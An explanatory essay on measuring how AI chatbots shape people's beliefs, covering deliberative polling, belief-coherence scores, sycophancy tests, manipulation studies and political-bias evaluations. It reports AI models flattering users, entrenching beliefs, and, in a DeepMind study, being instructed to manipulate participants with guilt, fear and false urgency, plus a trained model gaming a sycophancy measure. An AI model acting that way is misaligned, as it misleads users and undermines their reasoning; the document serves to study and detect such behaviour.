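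For these reasons, Kroner Dale and colleagues do not want companies to train models to match the polls. A company that did so could teach its chatbot to push opinion on each proposal by the right amount, using whatever arguments worked. They do not consider a correlation of 1 ideal either. They treat a correlation of zero or below as a warning, and they recommend using the comparison alongside tests of whether an AI gives people accurate beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly. The benchmark can reveal some kinds of bad influence, but a good result does not show that the influence was good.

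The comparison also suits some interpretive questions better than others. Citizens have a special claim to decide whether their country should have a wealth tax, because they will live under the law, but they have no similar authority over whether the Seattle General Strike was a failure. A deliberative poll on the strike would show how a cross-section of the public responds to the arguments, though a historian could reasonably ask why her response should be judged against theirs.

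### Objections to deliberative polling

Any faults in deliberative polling carry over to the comparison. One objection is that discussion makes people more extreme, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found in groups of like-minded people. Fishkin answers that deliberative polls avoid the conditions that cause this, since participants are randomly mixed, read balanced materials and do not have to reach a joint verdict. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) supports this with the 2019 poll, in which more than 500 voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. Compared with a control group, these voters became much less polarised in their views on policy and in their feelings about the other party.

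Tufts University's *Deliberative democracy* lists other criticisms, including the philosopher Nancy Fraser's argument that marginalised people often speak less freely when they must deliberate with powerful people. Fishkin and several colleagues tested for a related problem in 21 deliberative polls. *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022) found no strong or regular tendency for groups to move toward the opinions of their socially advantaged members. This is reassuring about the polls' results, but it does not fully answer Fraser, because a group can miss what some members would have said without moving toward the opinions of its advantaged members.

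The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that citizens who did not take part in the polls have no good reason to defer to those who did. Fishkin treats the results as advice to the public and to governments, which people remain free to reject. This answer is weaker for a chatbot trained to reproduce the results, because its users may never learn that there was advice to reject. Her objection is therefore another reason not to use the polls as a training target.

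It is also unclear how long the changes last. PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, says that the 2019 participants moderated their attitudes in the short run, and one of its discussion questions is worded as if they eventually returned to their old views. If they did, evaluators have to choose between people's opinions at the end of the weekend and their opinions a year later. The earlier opinions are closer to the discussion, but the later ones have persisted through ordinary life, including contact with one-sided sources.

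### Estimating informed opinion from surveys

Political scientists have also tried to estimate, without bringing anyone together, what an informed public would think. Larry Bartels did this for American presidential elections in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), and Scott Althaus for policy opinions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). They used surveys that recorded people's opinions, social characteristics and political knowledge to estimate how opinions differ between more and less informed people with similar social characteristics. They then predicted what each person's opinion would be if everyone were well informed.

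Suppose 60% of a population is poor and 40% is rich, and half of each group is well informed. Among poor people, 70% of the well informed support a policy and 50% of the others do. Among rich people, the figures are 40% and 50%. Actual support is then 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 45% = 54%. If everyone answered like the informed members of their group, support would be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%. An evaluator could compare an AI's effect with this four-point rise.

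The method is much cheaper than a deliberative poll and doesn't require a written briefing. Bartels used it to estimate that incumbent presidents had done almost five percentage points better than they would have with fully informed voters. But the method assumes that uninformed people, if they learned more, would think like informed people with the same income, education and so on. People who follow politics may differ from otherwise similar people in ways that surveys miss, such as having stronger ideological commitments, which others would not necessarily acquire by learning more facts. The method also estimates only the effect of knowing more, while participants in a deliberative poll have to answer each other's arguments as well.

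### Whether people's reasons fit their conclusions

DeliberationBench and the survey estimates both use opinion change as the standard. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) argues that opinion change is a poor sign of good deliberation because group pressure can also cause it. Its alternative, the Deliberative Reason Index, measures how closely people's level of agreement about the considerations matches their level of agreement about what to do.

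One of their cases was a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. The 12 jurors rated statements such as "Erosion from the Bloomfield Track is permanently damaging the coral reefs" and ranked five options, from closing the road to surfacing it with bitumen. For each pair of jurors, the researchers calculated one correlation between the two jurors' ratings and another between their rankings. A pair is consistent if the two correlations are similar, even if both are negative.

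Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives a simple version of the formula:

index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations, over all pairs).

In a jury of three, Anna and Ben might have a correlation of 0.8 on considerations and 0.7 on preferences, a gap of 0.1. Anna and Cara disagree on both, with correlations of −0.2 and −0.3, also a gap of 0.1. Ben and Cara have correlations of 0.3 and −0.5, a gap of 0.8, because they mildly agree about the considerations but tend to rank the options in opposite orders. The average gap is 0.33, and the index, which is one minus twice that average, is also 0.33. If Ben and Cara's gap fell to 0.1, the index would rise to 0.80, even if Anna and Cara still disagreed about the road as much as before.

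Among the Bloomfield jurors, the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute the low starting value to misleading political campaigns, which had divided people who largely agreed about what mattered. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied, and rose most where participants had first worked out together how they wanted to deliberate. In two control groups that only answered the surveys, it fell from 0.40 to 0.28 in one and rose from 0.43 to 0.45 in the other.

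An evaluator could calculate the index for a group of chatbot users before and after they each talked with the AI, without needing a poll on the same topic. The evaluator would not have to decide which opinions are best, but an AI could score well on consistency alone by misleading everyone in the same way. If a chatbot convinced all the jurors that surfacing the road would save the reefs, and they all ranked that option first, the index could be high even though their shared reason was false. The index is most useful once evaluators have checked the factual claims separately.

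Flechtner applied the index to groups of five AI models discussing topics from 12 citizens' assemblies. Their discussions scored almost as high as human ones on an automated measure of respect, justification and engagement (2.94 against 2.98 out of 4). But even with the norms of good deliberation explained in the prompt, the index rose by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. The models' initial answers were about a third as diverse as people's. Giving the models personas based on real participants made their answers more diverse than people's, but did not improve the index.

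These results concern models that talk to one another, so they do not show how a model affects a human user, but they are relevant to tests that use simulated users. Kroner Dale and colleagues hope to make DeliberationBench cheaper by testing each new model on simulated users and recruiting real people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. If the simulated users resemble one another as closely as Flechtner's models did, the simulation could reproduce the average shift and still miss a chatbot that pushes Democrats and Republicans apart. Kroner Dale and colleagues intend to check the simulation against human experiments, and that check should include the partisan gap as well as the averages.

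## Testing whether beliefs change in a coherent way

The Deliberative Reason Index measures how well people's reasons fit their conclusions at one moment. Evaluators can also check whether a belief's change over time makes sense given what the person believed before. Neither method requires a correct answer. Researchers have built several tests of how beliefs change, mostly for language models, from rules that a rational believer should follow whatever the truth turns out to be.

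### The martingale property

One of these rules is the martingale property: a rational believer cannot predict from a present credence which way it will move. Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.50 that Richard III killed the princes, and a laboratory is about to publish tests on some old bones. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the result will incriminate Richard, which would raise her credence to 0.80, and a 60% chance that it will not, which would lower it to 0.30. On average she expects to end at

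0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.50,

which is where she is now. If she expected to end at 0.60 on average, she would already have a reason to be more confident, and should not wait for the laboratory.

The rule applies to the average change in credence, not the most likely one. This reader's credence will probably fall, but if it rose instead, it would rise by more, so the average change is zero.

He and colleagues turned the rule into a measure called the Martingale Score. They take many statements, record the credence in each before and after a period of reasoning, and fit a straight line that predicts the belief shift from the prior credence (the one held at the start). The score is the slope of that line:

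slope = sum of (shift − average shift) × (prior − average prior) / sum of (prior − average prior)².

Suppose the priors for three statements are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the shifts are −0.1, 0 and +0.1. The average prior is 0.5 and the average shift is 0, so the numerator is (−0.1)(−0.3) + 0 + (0.1)(0.3) = 0.06, the denominator is 0.09 + 0 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the slope is about 0.33. The slope is positive because beliefs moved further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If the martingale property holds, the slope should be close to zero over many statements.

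A slope of zero does not guarantee that the property holds. If an AI raised all three credences by 0.10, the slope would be zero, but anyone who had seen those increases could have predicted the next one. An evaluator worried that an AI pushes everyone in the same direction therefore also needs to report the average shift.

### What He and colleagues found

These experiments tested language models, not people. He and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, three kinds of question. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They were given no special instructions, told to think critically, or told to argue only for what they already believed.

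| Questions | Average slope with step-by-step reasoning | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.037 | What happened |
| Whether a conference accepted a paper, given its abstract and reviews | 0.086 | The conference's decision |
| Value-laden questions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | None |

With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and kind of question. These slopes describe a single step of reasoning, so the effect could build up over a long answer. Debate produced less entrenchment, and on forecasts none of its slopes differed significantly from zero. The slope was higher for the Reddit questions than for the forecasts in 35 of 36 comparisons with the same model, instruction and technique.

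He and colleagues compared the slopes with Brier scores where they had outcomes. Combinations with slopes further from zero, in either direction, tended to be less accurate. On the fitted line for forecasts made step by step, a slope of 0 corresponds to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score a model would get by always answering 0.50. A slope of 0.04 corresponds to a higher, and therefore worse, score than 0.25. For the conference decisions, He and colleagues report the same link in their results section but write in their limitations section that the study did not demonstrate one.

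He and colleagues included the instruction to argue only for existing beliefs partly to check that the score worked, since this instruction should have produced the most entrenchment. On the forecasts, it usually did. But on the conference papers, it produced all three of the negative slopes for step-by-step reasoning, two of which were clearly different from zero, so the score failed the check in those cases.

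The way He and colleagues measured belief may be part of the problem. They had GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and give a probability after each step, rather than asking the models for their own credences. GPT-4o was prompted to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score may partly describe how GPT-4o reacts to an argument. Two people who rated about 20 problems each mostly agreed with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but they were also reacting to the same text.

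### Why a slope is hard to interpret

A change that makes beliefs more accurate can still produce a positive slope. Suppose the three priors in the example belong to a person whose ratings are too cautious. Nine in ten of the statements she rates 0.80 are true, and one in ten of those she rates 0.20 are true. After thinking it over, she changes these ratings to 0.90 and 0.10. The slope is still 0.33, but her average Brier score on these statements improves from 0.10 to 0.09. If only seven in ten of the statements she rated 0.80 were true, and three in ten of those she rated 0.20, the same changes would worsen her score from 0.22 to 0.25.

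The score does detect a fault in the cautious person, since a fully rational believer would have started at 0.90 and 0.10. But the fault was in her first ratings, and the reasoning corrected it, so an evaluator would be wrong to blame the reasoning. To tell whether the first ratings or the reasoning is at fault, the evaluator has to check her calibration, meaning whether about 80% of the statements she rates 0.80 are true, which requires an answer key.

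Noise in the first rating has the opposite effect. Imagine two people who both have a steady credence of 0.50, but one carelessly puts the slider at 0.40 and the other at 0.60. If both put it at 0.50 the second time, their shifts are +0.10 and −0.10 and the slope is −1, although neither has changed her mind. This is regression to the mean again. In a larger group, noise alone produces a slope of

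−(variance of the noise) / (variance of the first ratings).

If people's real credences have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the noise has one of 0.10, this comes to −0.01 / 0.10 = −0.10. A real slope of 0.10, about what He and colleagues found for the Reddit questions, would then show up as −0.01, and an evaluator would conclude that nobody was entrenched. Noise cannot explain the positive slopes in their experiments, because it would have made them smaller. But it would be a serious problem in a study of people, who use sliders imprecisely. A control group that rated the same statements twice would show how large the effect was.

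### Statements with no truth value

The calculation about Richard III assumes that the reader's credences obey the laws of probability. The usual reasons for obeying those laws, such as Joyce's argument from accuracy, assume that a statement is true or false. So it is unclear whether the martingale property applies to "The Seattle General Strike of 1919 was a failure" if there is no fact of the matter.

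On Field's account, the test can apply, because evidence can bear on whether the strike determinately failed. A historian with a credence of 0.10 should not expect it to rise on average as she reads more. On the theory that Williams describes, though, a historian who knows all the facts may hold either belief. If she switched from one to the other, evidence would not have caused the change, and it is hard to see why such changes would have to average out to zero.

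The rule makes even less sense for attitudes. Someone who expects to love opera after a season of attending it has no reason to love it today, because she expects her taste to change, and her present taste is not a mistake. Many of the questions on r/ChangeMyView mix taste or values with facts. The prompt nevertheless asked GPT-4o for the probability that an option was "the correct answer", which presupposes that there is one.

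We might still learn something from the slope about how a model reasons on such questions. If a model always finds more reasons for whichever side it started on, people on both sides could object to that without agreeing on the answer. But models may also start with a polite hedge on moral and political questions and take a firmer position as they reason. That would also produce a positive slope, and nobody can check whether the hedge or the final view was better calibrated.

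He et al. argue that the slopes on the Reddit questions probably indicate worse judgement, because slopes of similar size went with lower accuracy elsewhere. This argument relies heavily on the forecasting results. The link with accuracy was already doubtful for conference decisions, even though those have a recorded outcome. Later tests of different instructions also found no correlation between how much an instruction helped models with forecasts and how much it helped with academic reviews. If good forecasting does not carry over to judging papers, a measure validated on forecasts may not work for moral questions either, and there are no outcomes to check it against.

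### Separating flattery from evidence

An AI that changes its answer after hearing the user's opinion may be flattering her, or it may reasonably be treating her opinion as evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to tell these apart without needing a correct answer. They ask a model for a probability when the prompt contains no opinion, when it says that a named person, such as Emma, expects a particular answer, and when it says "I" instead of "Emma". If Emma's opinion and the user's are equally good evidence, any additional shift when the opinion is the user's is sycophancy.

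They measure changes in log odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), which gives small probabilities enough weight. Suppose a model's probability is 0.60 at first, 0.65 given Emma's opinion and 0.75 given the user's. The sycophancy score is the change in log odds from 0.65 to 0.75, which is 1.10 − 0.62 = 0.48. All six untrained models in the main comparison had significant positive scores. The scores ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.52, to 1.16 for the smallest Llama model, enough to move it from 0.50 to 0.76.

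The comparison depends on the user and Emma being equally credible. This is a reasonable assumption for a moral judgement about strangers in a story, which was one of the tasks, but less reasonable when a user asks about her own workplace, which she probably knows better than Emma does. Atwell and colleagues also point out that the second condition may contain some sycophancy, because a user who mentions only one opinion may be hinting that she shares it.

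Their other measure tests whether a model's answer follows from its own assumptions. Suppose the question is whether a man in a story was wrong to read his sister's diary, and the new evidence is that he told his friends what it said. The model states its prior that he was wrong, say 0.50. It also states how likely the evidence would be if he was wrong (0.60) and if he was not (0.30). Bayes' rule then gives the credence it ought to have:

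(0.50 × 0.60) / (0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.30) = 0.67.

If the model instead gives 0.80, its Bayesian error is 0.13. If the user then says she thinks he was wrong, and the model goes up to 0.90, the error grows to 0.23. But the same remark might push a model that had updated too little, and given 0.55, up to 0.65, which would cut its error from 0.12 to 0.02. Atwell and colleagues found both patterns, and they rightly refuse to count the second as better reasoning, because the model got closer by accident. The first pattern is mostly arithmetic, since flattery that raises an answer that is already too high has to increase the error.

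A model can update its beliefs coherently and still hold a false one. For example, suppose a model has a prior of 0.95 that NASA faked the moon landings, and considers NASA's photographs equally likely whether or not the landings were real. By Bayes' rule, the photographs should leave its belief at 0.95. If it stays there, its Bayesian error is zero, because the test takes as given both the prior and the model's view of the photographs, which are the source of the mistake.

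A sycophantic AI may lead a user to count her own opinion twice. If she tells a chatbot that she is fairly sure the Seattle strike failed, and this makes the chatbot more confident that it did, she may take its answer as independent support and become surer still. A user who was fairly sure of the opposite would move the other way. Across many users, this would appear as a positive martingale slope.

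### Whether beliefs respond to evidence

A different test asks whether beliefs change more when there is new evidence than when there is none. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, propose an Evidence Sensitivity Index for this:

index = share of sessions with new evidence in which the belief changes − share of sessions without it in which the belief changes.

If a belief changes in 80% of sessions with new evidence and 20% of sessions without it, the index is 0.60. An index of zero would mean that new evidence made no difference to how often beliefs changed, and a negative index would mean that they changed more often without it.

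Myakala and colleagues calculated the index from 2,400 written or generated histories, each covering 10 to 50 conversations with an imaginary user whose opinions develop over time. Models had to estimate the user's beliefs after each conversation. When they could look up earlier conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest index, 0.63, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro with 0.58 and GPT-4o with 0.42. A small Llama model reached only 0.19, and all four models are now old.

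The index measures how well a model keeps track of someone else's opinions. The paper describes a low index as a sign that a model nudges users toward its own views, but the experiment cannot show that because the histories were fixed in advance and contained no real users to influence. The index also does not account for the direction of a change. If a user read good evidence that a vaccine was safe and the model concluded that she now trusted the vaccine less, that would count as sensitivity to evidence.

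The idea could still be useful in an experiment with people. Evaluators could randomly assign participants to an AI that shows them documents about the Seattle strike they had not seen, or to one that restates its opinion warmly and at length. If 50% of people changed their ratings in the first group and 45% in the second, the index would be only 0.05, suggesting that most of the AI's influence had little to do with the documents. Evaluators would not need to know whether the strike failed, but they would have to decide what counts as new evidence. That is easy for a payroll record and harder for an eloquent argument about what "failure" means. Myakala and colleagues mark evidence as verifiable for health and product choices, but not for politics or personal values.

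### What it would take to test people

Tests of coherence need more data about people than most persuasion experiments collect. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, come closer than most to collecting enough. In their experiments, 255 people discussed a statement with an AI, in most cases GPT-5, and usually rated their agreement again after each of its messages. Among the 84 people who discussed "Social media are making people stupid", 44 barely changed their ratings. The other 40 shifted toward the AI's side by an average of 44 points out of 100, mostly early on, and then went part of the way back. Ratings taken only at the start and end would not have shown this partial reversal.

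Even so, an evaluator could not calculate a meaningful martingale slope from these ratings. The AI supported the statement if the person's first rating was 50 or below and opposed it otherwise, so it always argued for the side the person had not taken. If people who started at 20 and 80 each moved 20 points toward the AI's side, their shifts would be +20 and −20, and the slope would be −0.67. This would show only that the AI was persuasive, even though a negative slope looks like the opposite of entrenchment. To avoid this problem, experimenters would have to choose the AI's side at random.

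They would also need many statements. Suppose three perfectly rational people with credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the same statement all learn something that is twice as likely if the statement is true as if it is false. They should move to 0.33, 0.67 and 0.89, which gives a slope of −0.07. This is consistent with the martingale property, which concerns what a person should expect before she knows which way the evidence will point. Everyone may get evidence that points the same way on a single statement, but across a hundred statements some of it should point each way, and the effect should largely cancel.

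The experiments by Moore and colleagues included only nine control conversations, in which people discussed an unrelated subject. That is enough for a rough check that the AI was persuasive, but far too few to estimate how much of the slope comes from noise. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that asking people for a rating after every message can change their answers, for example by encouraging them to stay consistent. Experimenters could measure this effect by asking a random half of the participants for ratings only at the beginning and the end. They would also have to ask for credences, whereas Moore and colleagues asked how much people agreed with statements such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role".

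Language models playing users would again be cheaper to test than people, but Moore and colleagues found another reason for caution. Ordinary models in this role changed their views more when the other side merely repeated that the statement was true or false than when GPT-5 argued with them. The researchers did not test repetition on people, but people seem unlikely to find it more convincing than an argument. A coherence test on these simulated users would therefore mostly measure how the models behave when playing users, rather than how people change their beliefs.

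### When a test becomes a target

If a measure of coherence worked, a company might want to train its chatbot to score well on it. Atwell and colleagues tried something close to this by training the smallest Llama model to give answers that fit its own assumptions. One version of the training cut the model's extra deference to the user, compared with a third person called Emma, from 1.16 to 0.12. But this was partly because the model started to follow Emma, whose opinion's effect rose from about zero to 0.66. The model's total movement toward an opinion that the user expressed fell by only about a third.

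In 2026, experimenters trained language models on one proposed sign of truth-seeking and tested them on others, such as consistency between answers or willingness to say something unwelcome. About half the time, the training either failed to improve the other measure or made it worse. None of the models in that comparison became more accurate at forecasting. However, rewarding models for covering the considerations that people had raised about a question improved several other measures, and rewarding accurate forecasts directly did improve forecasts. The results are preliminary, but they are evidence against the idea that all these tests measure one underlying quality that developers could improve by training on whichever test is easiest to use.

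*AI for AI for Epistemics*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that as AI systems take over more of the work of building tools that help people reason, developers with enough computing power will be able to improve those tools very quickly. But they need some measure of what counts as better. Where no ground truth is available, they may build a tool that scores extremely well on the wrong measure, and it could steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Forethought is least worried about forecasting, where events reveal the errors, and most worried about conceptual research, where people may not be able to tell a clarifying idea from a merely satisfying one. The article leaves open what it would mean for a tool to be well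 calibrated on such questions.

A model could easily get a good Martingale Score without reasoning well. A model that never changed its mind would have a shift of zero on every statement, and therefore a slope of zero. A model that changed its mind at random would also have a slope of zero on average. Developers could catch some of these failures by testing a trained model on questions with known answers and stopping if its accuracy fell, but a model might do well on those questions and still reason badly about questions without known answers.

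Coherence tests are safer to use for detecting problems than for confirming that a belief is right. If a test finds a steep slope or a large extra shift toward the user's opinion, evaluators have reason to read the conversations and look for the cause, even when they can't say what the right answer is. A good result doesn't give them similar reason to trust the belief someone ends up with. For example, two historians could revise their views of the Seattle strike coherently for years, each weighing every document by her own standards, and end up with credences of 0.05 and 0.95 that it was a failure.

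## Judging how the AI influences people, not where they end up

Two people can reach opposite views of the Seattle strike after equally fair conversations with an AI. An evaluator who cannot say which view is right can still check whether the AI manipulated anyone, whether it treated both sides alike, whether it told people about the serious alternatives, and whether those people stand by their new views after thinking them over. Similarly, a court can overturn a conviction because the prosecution hid evidence, without deciding whether the defendant was guilty.

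### Counting manipulative techniques

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) proposed studying the mechanisms an AI uses to persuade people and the model features that make them possible. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach in an experiment. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers people facts and reasons they can think over, from manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. An AI can manipulate someone into a true belief, so evaluators can look for manipulation without knowing the answer to the disputed question.

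The Google DeepMind researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a policy, divided money between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. Some then discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to promote one option. In one version, the researchers also instructed it to use particular manipulative techniques, and in the other they instructed it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group read cards that also favoured one option, so comparing the groups shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

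For the policy conversations, a language model checked each of the AI's replies for eight techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people, making participants doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, social pressure, and false urgency or scarcity. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the AI was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. The share of conversations affected could be much higher than 8.8%. If each reply had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a technique, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.912⁵). The true share is probably lower than 37%, because manipulative replies are likely to cluster in the same conversations.

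More manipulation did not reliably increase the AI's influence. On policy, both versions of the AI changed beliefs more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On investments, the version told to manipulate made more people more certain of a view they already held. On supplements, that version switched more people to its side, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

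Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning others was associated with more. These correlations do not show the effect of each technique, because the AI may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct them for multiple comparisons. Randomly assigning the AI one technique at a time would show each technique's effect more clearly.

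A low count does not show that a conversation was fair. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as having transparent goals, but the AI's goal was hidden in both versions, even in replies that contained none of the eight techniques. An AI could also mislead people without raising the count, by being selective about which accurate facts it presents. Some of the techniques are manipulative only in certain circumstances. For example, an AI's warning that a vote is on Friday creates false urgency only if the date is wrong. Evaluators therefore still need to check some facts, such as the date of a vote, but they don't need to decide how anyone should vote.

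### Whether opposing sides get equal treatment

An AI is even-handed if it treats opposing sides of a contested question equally. Evaluators usually test this with paired prompts, which make the same request from opposite political positions. For example, one prompt might ask for an essay defending the Democratic approach to healthcare, and the other for one defending the Republican approach. A grader then compares the two replies.

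Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether the replies in a pair had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded how often replies acknowledged opposing views and how often the AI refused. Published scores on all three measures are available for four of the six models.

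| Model | Even-handedness | Replies acknowledging opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. All six models now have successors.

A model can score well on even-handedness while often ignoring the other side, as Claude Opus 4.1 did in more than half of its replies. A model that writes equally strong one-sided essays for both sides is even-handed, but each user sees only one of the essays. If Democrats mostly ask for the Democratic case and Republicans for the Republican one, a perfectly even-handed AI could push them further apart.

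Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also grading its own replies. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader, the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The models may agree more often because they apply the rules more consistently, or because they miss the same problems. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed most about Llama 4's replies. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

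OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test for slant that uses about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question for each of 100 topics. The wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model scores each reply from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It checks whether the reply dismisses the user's viewpoint, amplifies the user's slant, presents political opinions as the AI's own, covers one side selectively, or refuses without a good reason.

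OpenAI found little bias in replies to neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias in replies to charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but this figure is hard to interpret because most conversations are not political. If one response in 200 were about politics, up to 2% of the political ones could be biased.

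Both companies graded their own products by their own definitions. Evaluators could instead ask users whether an answer seems slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall and two coauthors did this and found that users overwhelmingly perceived left-leaning slants in some of the most popular models. Simple prompting made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. This method takes the judgement away from the companies, but people may see a slant in any answer that contradicts a false belief they hold.

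Paired prompts can also reward false balance. A grader who expects similarly strong evidence in both replies would mark an AI down for finding little evidence that recent warming is natural.

### Why an AI cannot be fully neutral

Even on questions of value, an AI cannot treat every view equally in every respect. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that it is unattainable in theory and hard to approach in practice, because training data, design choices and the setting in which people use an AI all introduce bias.

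Abortion shows why it is difficult for an AI to be neutral. If the AI gave every position equal space, it would favour positions that few people hold. If it gave each position space in proportion to its support, it would favour the majority. If it refused to discuss the subject, it would help no one, which would matter most to people with few other sources. Each policy is neutral in some respects but not others, so choosing between them requires a view about which kind of neutrality matters most.

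Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend approximating neutrality and describe eight ways to do so, whether in a single output, a whole AI system or all the systems available to people. For instance, several AIs with different leanings might together offer a fair range of views even though none is neutral.

The paired-prompt results are meaningful even though full neutrality is impossible. Llama 4's score of 66% shows unequal treatment that the higher-scoring models mostly avoided. But even a score of 100% would show only that a model had met one definition of fairness.

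### Truth-seeking and neutrality in US policy

The US government also treats accuracy and neutrality as separate requirements. Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

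*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. It notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Agencies may ask sellers for the results of bias tests, including tests with political prompt pairs, and ask how a model handles information that is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation".

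Separating the principles helps only if officials sort questions correctly. The order names only one example of a dogma, "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and lists the concept of systemic racism under it. Whether lenders reject black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances is a factual question, though what to do about it is not. If an agency treated the whole subject as ideology, it could penalise an accurate answer.

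Critics object to both the tests and the standard. Hickok (2026) argues that Vought's memo lets sellers evaluate themselves. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and its coalition partners warn that the government would have wide discretion to decide who had violated "ideological neutrality" because the term is undefined.

The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, has since dropped a disputed ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" from its AI contract clause, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The new clause keeps the duties to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty, and the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that this phrase could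 mean very different things to different people.

*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Department of Defense kept both principles in its guidance. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a potential violation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A contractor could dispute a notice about a wrong date by producing a record, but if the notice were about ideology, the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as ideological.

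### Whether an answer covers the reasonable views

Evaluators can also check whether a single answer presents the range of reasonable views. AI researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of positions people consider acceptable in public debate. Evaluators compare the AI's answer with a reference set of views that people support or consider defensible.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two measures:

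coverage = views in both the answer and the reference set / views in the reference set,

validity = views in both the answer and the reference set / views in the answer.

Suppose historians recognise five defensible views of the Seattle strike, and an AI presents four views, three of which are on their list. Its coverage is 3/5 = 0.60 and its validity is 3/4 = 0.75. Another AI could get perfect coverage by listing 20 views that include all five, but its validity would be only 0.25. Evaluators need both measures, because an AI scored only on coverage could improve its score by listing many views, including ones that nobody can defend.

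One benchmark, OP-Bench, builds its reference set from people's written responses to 60 questions. According to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), the benchmark groups people with similar opinions. A judge model then predicts how well an AI's answer would represent each person, from 1 to 5, and the benchmark averages these ratings within each group. An answer that mentions a view only to dismiss it should therefore get little credit. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who created the benchmark, reported in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025) that the models they tested scored only about 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1.

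Other benchmarks take views from ordinary discussion. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which extracts opinions from crowd discussions and checks which of them an AI's answer expresses. It also describes work by Majer and colleagues, who identified perspectives in book reviews and compared AI output with equally large samples of human reviews. Their method suits questions such as what *Frankenstein* is about, because evaluators can check whether AI reviews cover as many perspectives as human ones without deciding how many an ideal answer would contain.

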